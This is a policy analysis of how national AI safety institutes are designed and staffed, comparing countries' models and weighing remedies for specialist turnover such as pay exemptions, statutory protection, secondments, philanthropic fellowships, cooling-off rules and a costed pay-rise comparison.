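Most other countries have placed an institute inside an existing body, paid outside researchers, or asked several agencies to work together, rather than build a large testing organisation from scratch. The staffing and funding figures in the table date from around the time of each launch unless another date is given, and are not current totals.

| Country | Start | Main design | Funding | Staff |
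|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Public agency with officials from several ministries | Unknown | About 30 in late 2025 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | University research centre | S$50 million for the host centre, announced in 2022 | Unknown |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state-funded research institute | Unknown | About 30 planned |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government office that works through research bodies | C$50 million over five years | Unknown |
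| France | January 2025 | Network of four public bodies | Unknown | No separate workforce announced |
| India | January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025, due to open in early 2026 | Part of the industry department | A$29.9 million | Unknown |

None of these institutes is known to have published a turnover rate, so the following discussion of retention is based on each institute's design rather than on counts of departures.

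Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, but several other ministries help run it and lend it officials. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, was also an executive at the insurance company Sompo Japan. Borrowed officials bring knowledge of their own ministries and can use what they learn when they return, but the institute loses them just as they have become experienced.

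If every secondment lasted two years, half the seconded staff would leave each year. In December 2025 the Japanese government discussed expanding its institute towards 200 people, about the size of its British counterpart. If all 200 were on two-year secondments, the ministries would have to send 100 new people a year. The institute would almost certainly need more specialists of its own, especially for tests that take months to learn.

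Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. A university can pay research salaries outside the civil service scale and offer academic titles, students and time to publish, which may help it keep researchers who would not stay long at a ministry. But university research posts often last only as long as a grant, and the centre's S$50 million also had to fund work on other technologies, such as ways to analyse data without exposing it.

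South Korea's institute is part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. If the government cut the AI safety programme, its researchers might be able to move to another project at the same employer, which makes the job less risky than a one-year contract in Brussels. It also means the host could keep researchers who leave the safety institute.

Canada's government set up a small office in its industry department and gave much of the research to two other organisations. CIFAR, a research charity, funds scientists at universities and elsewhere, while the National Research Council works on the government's priorities. Canada's C$50 million in funding comes to C$10 million a year, which is too little to match the UK institute's staff but enough to support a fair number of academic projects.

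This design keeps researchers in their existing jobs, so the government doesn't have to compete with AI companies on salary for each of them. But it gives the government little control over their work. A professor can change subject when a grant ends, and may be unable to drop everything to test a model before its release. The office itself is also vulnerable to staff leaving. If it had five staff, one departure could remove the only person who knew how to turn a technical result into advice for a minister.

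France's institute, which is not a new legal body, coordinates the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. India likewise relies on partner institutions, mainly universities and research organisations, which a central hub coordinates.

The French and Indian networks can use their partners' experienced staff immediately, but each partner decides how much time its staff contribute. Turnover figures would miss some of the resulting losses, such as when an Inria researcher switches from testing language models to medical imaging but stays at Inria. France and India would need to track how many hours people spend on AI safety, and how long they keep working on it, to find out whether their networks retain expertise.

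Australia put its institute inside a government department, a design closer to Britain's original one. It could face the same problem of fitting specialist pay into civil service rules, with much less money. The government planned to open it in early 2026, so any turnover rate would still mean little.

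## Remedies for losing specialist staff

A government institute can try to keep its specialists longer, plan for them to leave after a few years, or pay outside organisations to do some of the work. There are no published turnover rates for AI institutes, so most of the evidence on these remedies comes from other public bodies.

### Exemptions from normal pay rules

Higher pay narrows the gap with AI companies and with nonprofits such as METR. The UK's AISI already does this through its technical allowance. It has not announced what its new "non-standard reward approaches" will be, but it could delay part of its specialists' pay, as companies do. If it set aside £20,000 a year for each specialist and paid out the money after three years, anyone who left after two would lose £40,000. But people might leave as soon as they were paid.

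In the United States, Congress would have to lift the pay ceiling. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts at the US centre outside the normal rules. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would allow them to be paid as much as the Vice President, who earns $292,300. The current limit for the centre's testers is $197,200. The proposed maximum is slightly above METR's lowest advertised salary for researchers but far below its highest.

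Paying all 15 experts the maximum instead of $197,200 would cost about $1.4 million more a year. That is 7 per cent of the $20 million a year that the bill authorises, so the funding could cover more than 15 experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear. If the limit stays, some testers could earn $95,000 more than colleagues who do similar work, which might itself lead people to leave.

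The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would raise the limit on specially paid experts across NIST from 15 to 30. It would also extend NIST's power to hire them to the end of 2035.

American financial regulators have had much broader exemptions. In 1989, after a wave of bank failures, Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay but required them to keep it comparable across agencies, which discourages them from bidding for one another's staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission gained similar freedom in 2002, after about a third of its staff had left in three years. But the technology boom had just ended and there were fewer well-paid private jobs, so it is hard to tell how much the higher pay helped.

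Some bank regulators charge the banks they supervise, and a similar levy on AI developers could pay for specialists. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, 50 specialists would cost $17.5 million a year, or $3.5 million from each of five companies. The levy would protect salaries from annual budget disputes but would not remove the legal limit on them. The law would also have to set the charge, because a company that could withhold payment would have power over the people testing its models.

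### How long a new pay system takes

Governments can be slow to use a pay exemption. In 2014, Congress authorised a special system for the US Department of Homeland Security to hire cybersecurity experts, but the department didn't open it until November 2021. It had hired one person by May 2022, according to Government Executive's *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One* (2022). By April 2023 it had hired about 80, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires after nearly* (2023), although it had expected to make 150 offers in the first year.

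Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, told Congress in *Testimony of Eric Hysen* that nearly 25,000 people had applied by May 2024. The department had made more than 345 offers, and 189 people, fewer than 1% of applicants, had started work. He said that security vetting sometimes determined how quickly recruits could start.

The department's inspector general later found that the system had brought in only several hundred of the 2,000 people originally estimated. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the inspector general still listed lower pay than in the private sector, complex clearance rules and inconsistent recruitment among the obstacles to hiring technical staff.

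Hysen's retention figure looks much better. He said the system kept 94 per cent of its staff for two years, compared with an average of 80 per cent in the technology industry. That would mean annual turnover of about 3 per cent. But hardly anyone had joined early enough to complete two years by May 2024, and more than half of the 189 had arrived in the previous 13 months, so the figure probably includes many recent recruits who had little time to leave. Hysen acknowledged that the department needed data over a longer period.

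An AI institute could move faster, because it needs a few dozen specialists and would not have to design a pay system covering 17 kinds of cybersecurity work. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary set each expert's salary.

### Protection in law

Higher pay does little to retain staff who expect the next administration to close the institute. Obernolte wants to establish the US centre in law for this reason, saying it is "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports the idea, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

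Lawmakers have proposed three versions:

| Proposal | Annual funding for the centre | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Unknown | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Published as a discussion draft on 4 June |

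The draft's higher figure comes from FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* explains that a committee approved an earlier version of the Senate bill in 2024, but it did not become law.

H.R. 9363 passed its committee by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment too. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members agreed to add work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on tracking AI that does AI research. The centre's staff would therefore have more to do, but no increase in the authorised budget.

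The bill would require an annual report to Congress on the centre's staffing gaps, with recommendations on recruitment and retention. It would also let the director publish evaluations, although information companies supplied would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it. However, the director would have no fixed term, and the law establishing the centre would expire after five years.

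Any of these bills that has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers. The centre has supporters in both parties, but the new majority may prefer its own bill.

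Even a permanent law would not guarantee anyone's job. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by law in 2018, but its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the people dismissed included some of CISA's red-team specialists.

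Rebuilding CISA has been slow. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted to hire about 600 people and thought it would take at least a year. The administration's budget, however, proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. In September about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance (IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). By late November CISA had added more than 200 people and waived its hiring limits.

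### Arm's-length status, budgets and directors

An arm's-length body has its own board and managers, while ministers set its budget and broad aims. This can protect staff from sudden changes of policy and give the body more control over pay. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government would legislate to give AISI this status. AISI is still part of the Cabinet Office.

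Parliament has already created a similar body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. The 2022 law that established ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A comparable guarantee would reassure recruits at AISI, but greater independence from ministers could reduce the institute's access to secret information and its influence on decisions. An agreement with the Cabinet Office could preserve some of that access.

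Multi-year budgets address only the risk that the money for a specialist's salary will run out. H.R. 9363 authorises funding for six years, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. An appropriation that the centre could spend over several years would let it promise longer jobs, but would give Congress less control if the centre performed badly. Secure funding is also not enough by itself to keep specialists, as the departures from AISI show.

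A fixed term for the director would help staff predict who will set their priorities, but only if the law also limits dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, yet President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years after Comey took office. However, strong protection against dismissal can keep a poor director in office.

### Planned turnover

An institute can also hire specialists for a set period, accepting that many will not stay. The best-known example is DARPA, the US military's research agency, which usually appoints its programme managers for three to five years. Their successors bring recent knowledge from universities and industry.

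DARPA's long record of successful research, including early work on the internet, shows that an agency can do well with short appointments. But its programme managers mostly choose and fund outside teams, which can carry on when a manager leaves. A departing model tester may take skills that nobody else in the institute has. Overlapping appointments would reduce this loss. If each tester spent the last two months of a four-year term working alongside a successor, the overlap would add about 4 per cent to the institute's salary costs.

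Temporary jobs can attract technical staff quickly. The US Tech Force, a federal programme, hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Hysen told Congress that more than 6,000 people had applied to the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, announced in February 2024. Only seven had started work by June, though, and 19 more were completing the joining process.

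Secondments let people try government work without giving up their jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows American federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible nonprofits, generally for up to two years with a possible two-year extension. The original employer can keep paying the person's salary, and the agency can reimburse the employer. This eases the problem of low federal pay and the risk of having no job to return to.

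The Act does not cover employees of ordinary companies, so the US centre could use it to borrow a university researcher but not an engineer from OpenAI. Borrowing from a small nonprofit could leave it without someone to supervise its junior staff. H.R. 9363 would let the centre exchange staff with institutes abroad. This would not enlarge the total workforce but could spread knowledge of difficult tests.

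### Fellows paid by philanthropists

Some philanthropic programmes pay fellows to work in government, which lets agencies use specialists they could not afford or did not have permission to hire. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded largely by Coefficient Giving, has placed fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices. In 2023 Politico reported complaints that a donor with ties to AI companies was paying people who helped shape AI policy.

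Host offices direct the fellows' work, which limits the donor's control, but a donor can still influence which experts are available and what they are likely to consider important. The agency may also come to depend on the donor. Twenty fellows on $160,000 each would cost $3.2 million a year, almost a third of the US centre's annual appropriation. If the donor stopped paying, the centre could lose all 20 at once.

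The Future of AI Innovation Act would allow these arrangements but regulate them. Fellows and agency heads would have to certify that the fellows would not perform "inherently governmental functions", which are decisions and duties reserved for public officials. For example, a fellow could measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but could not decide whether to restrict the model's export. Inspectors general would report each year on how many fellows an agency used, what they did and who paid them.

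The certificates would do little about a fellow's subtler influence, such as emphasising one danger over another when advising an official. Congress could at least use the annual reports to decide where to look for such influence. The bill's definition of a fellow also includes contractors and consultants, so the paperwork could discourage agencies from using outside experts who have no philanthropic funding.

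### Faster hiring and better careers

Even people who accept lower pay may give up if hiring takes too long. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, said that AISI had piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. He also said that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make people with rare technical skills harder to identify. Hiding names reduces some kinds of bias, so an institute could keep names hidden in the first stage and have specialists assess candidates' published work later.

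Security vetting is harder to shorten safely. An institute could let recruits begin with public models and unclassified tests while they wait, but this helps only if there is enough of this work.

Better planning would let managers start recruiting before a vacancy appears. In January 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre, fully followed only three of 15 recommended practices for planning its cybersecurity workforce and did not follow nine at all. The audit did not cover the centre's AI specialists, so it suggests a weakness in the department rather than a cause of departures from the centre.

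A technical career ladder offers promotion and higher pay to people who would rather keep testing models than manage staff. Wallich said rigid promotion rules in Britain can frustrate people. AISI already has several technical levels, but promotion to the highest adds only £10,000. Rewards also need clear conditions. ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent* reports that CISA has tied a pay incentive to employees' job categories and performance ratings. This may stop managers from paying for skills the agency doesn't need, but ratings are a poor guide to whether a rival employer wants someone.

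An institute could also promise its staff a share of its computing power for their own research and a decision within, say, 30 days on whether they can publish it. Nobody has measured how much longer such conditions make people stay. The main objection is that research time leaves fewer hours for urgent tests.

Workload limits address burnout more directly. An institute could decide in advance which tests to drop if a company supplied a model late, so that managers made that choice instead of exhausted testers. However, a dropped test might have found a serious danger. No AI institute has published a comparison of staff turnover before and after introducing such a limit.

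### Buying the work from outside

If an institute cannot hire enough specialists, it can pay a university, nonprofit or company to do some of the research. This avoids the government's pay scale and gives the institute access to an established team. It works best for a well-defined task that does not need secret information, such as building a public benchmark.

Contractors can be expensive. Emran Mian, then the top official in AISI's parent department, told the Public Accounts Committee that British departments could save a combined £105.5 million a year if they adopted the government's digital pay framework and replaced contractors with permanent staff. But headcount controls sometimes stop departments from recruiting permanent staff even when they have the money, so they may have to use contractors even if contractors cost more.

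An institute that contracts out testing still needs at least a few specialists who can judge the work. If a contractor reports that a model cannot break into a computer network, the model may lack the ability, or the contractor may have given it poor tools or too little time. The institute's specialists need to be able to specify the test, inspect the model's attempts and repeat some of them. They should also know which other companies the contractor works for.

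Contracts do not create new specialists. If a government pays to borrow five of a nonprofit's best testers, the nonprofit has five fewer for other work. A long contract can help more if it gives the nonprofit enough security to train new people.

### Limits on moving to AI companies

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before taking certain jobs, or limits what they can do in them. Its main purpose is to stop officials from using public office or confidential information to help a future employer. It can also delay departures by making a move to a company less attractive. The case of Matt Clifford shows why many people want stricter rules.

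Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic while remaining ARIA's chair. In August they agreed safeguards, including that he would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026).

Clifford's appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote that it created "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford announced on 7 September that he was resigning (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but Onwurah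 thought questions remained (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the government arranged the search for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department manages conflicts of interest.

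The immediate problem was that Clifford intended to hold posts at ARIA and Anthropic at the same time. A rule requiring him to leave ARIA before joining Anthropic would have prevented this overlap. A waiting period between the two jobs would also have given some of his confidential knowledge time to become outdated.

Britain already has rules on the jobs that former ministers and senior officials take after leaving office. Liam Booth-Smith left his post as chief of staff at 10 Downing Street in May 2024 and joined Anthropic a year later, after taking advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025)). The committee also advised the former prime minister Rishi Sunak on working for Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) says the committee considered the decisions Sunak had made in office and the information and influence he might offer the company.

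The same delay would be much harder on a junior model tester. Someone who wanted to leave AISI for a £260,000 job at Anthropic would lose £260,000 by waiting a year without pay. Even if AISI kept paying them £110,000, they would lose £150,000, and AISI would be paying someone who no longer worked there. Candidates who foresee this may decide not to join. A strict rule would also undermine fixed terms, because a company researcher on a two-year posting would have to stay out of the industry for three years.

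Narrower limits could prevent the worst conflicts with fewer drawbacks. Testers could be required to stop working on a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job there. After leaving, they could take the job but not contact former colleagues about the company's tests for a year. The use of confidential knowledge would still be difficult to police, so a longer wait may be reasonable for directors and others who know several companies' secrets. There is no good measurement of how many AI specialists such rules deter.

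### What a pay rise would cost and save

The following comparison asks whether a £20,000 pay rise for 50 specialists would save enough through lower turnover to pay for itself. It uses illustrative figures based on AISI's pay scale:

- Each specialist earns £110,000 and costs £150,000 a year, including pension, payroll tax and equipment.
- The rise is an addition to the technical allowance, with 15 per cent payroll tax but no pension contribution.
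- It cuts annual turnover from 25 to 20 per cent, so ten people leave each year instead of 12.5. This is a slightly larger proportional fall than the one North Carolina's teacher bonus produced.
- Each vacancy lasts six months and costs £20,000 to fill.
- A recruit then works at half the normal output for six months, while a colleague spends a fifth of their time training them.

The pay rise costs £1.15 million a year. If V is the value of a specialist's work in a year, the cost of one departure is:

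0.5V − £75,000 + 0.25V + 0.1V + £20,000 = 0.85V − £55,000

The first term is the work lost during the six-month vacancy, and the £75,000 is what the institute saves by not employing anyone in the post during that time. The next two terms are the recruit's lower output and the time the colleague spends training them.

| Value of a specialist's work per year | Cost of one departure | Annual saving from 2.5 fewer departures |
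|---|---|---|
| £150,000 | £72,500 | £181,250 |
| £300,000 | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| £450,000 | £327,500 | £818,750 |
| £600,000 | £455,000 | £1,137,500 |
| £750,000 | £582,500 | £1,456,250 |

The rise pays for itself only if a specialist's work is worth at least about £606,000 a year, or four times what the specialist costs. The work of someone who finds dangerous flaws before a model's release could be worth that much, but an institute would struggle to prove it to a finance ministry. Higher pay may also attract better applicants, which the calculation leaves out.

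Raising pay for only the ten team leaders would cost £230,000 a year. If their turnover also fell from 25 to 20 per cent, the institute would prevent one departure every two years. Each leader directs four people, who might get a quarter less done for six months after the leader left. If each person's work is worth £450,000 a year, losing a leader would cost £552,500, and the rise would save about £276,000 a year. The rise would therefore be worthwhile for the leaders, but not for all 50 specialists.

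Faster hiring could save more than the general pay rise. If a specialist's work is worth £450,000 a year, cutting each vacancy from six months to three would save £75,000 per departure. At 25 per cent turnover, that comes to £937,500 a year, compared with £818,750 from the pay rise. The institute could spend part of the saving on extra recruiters.
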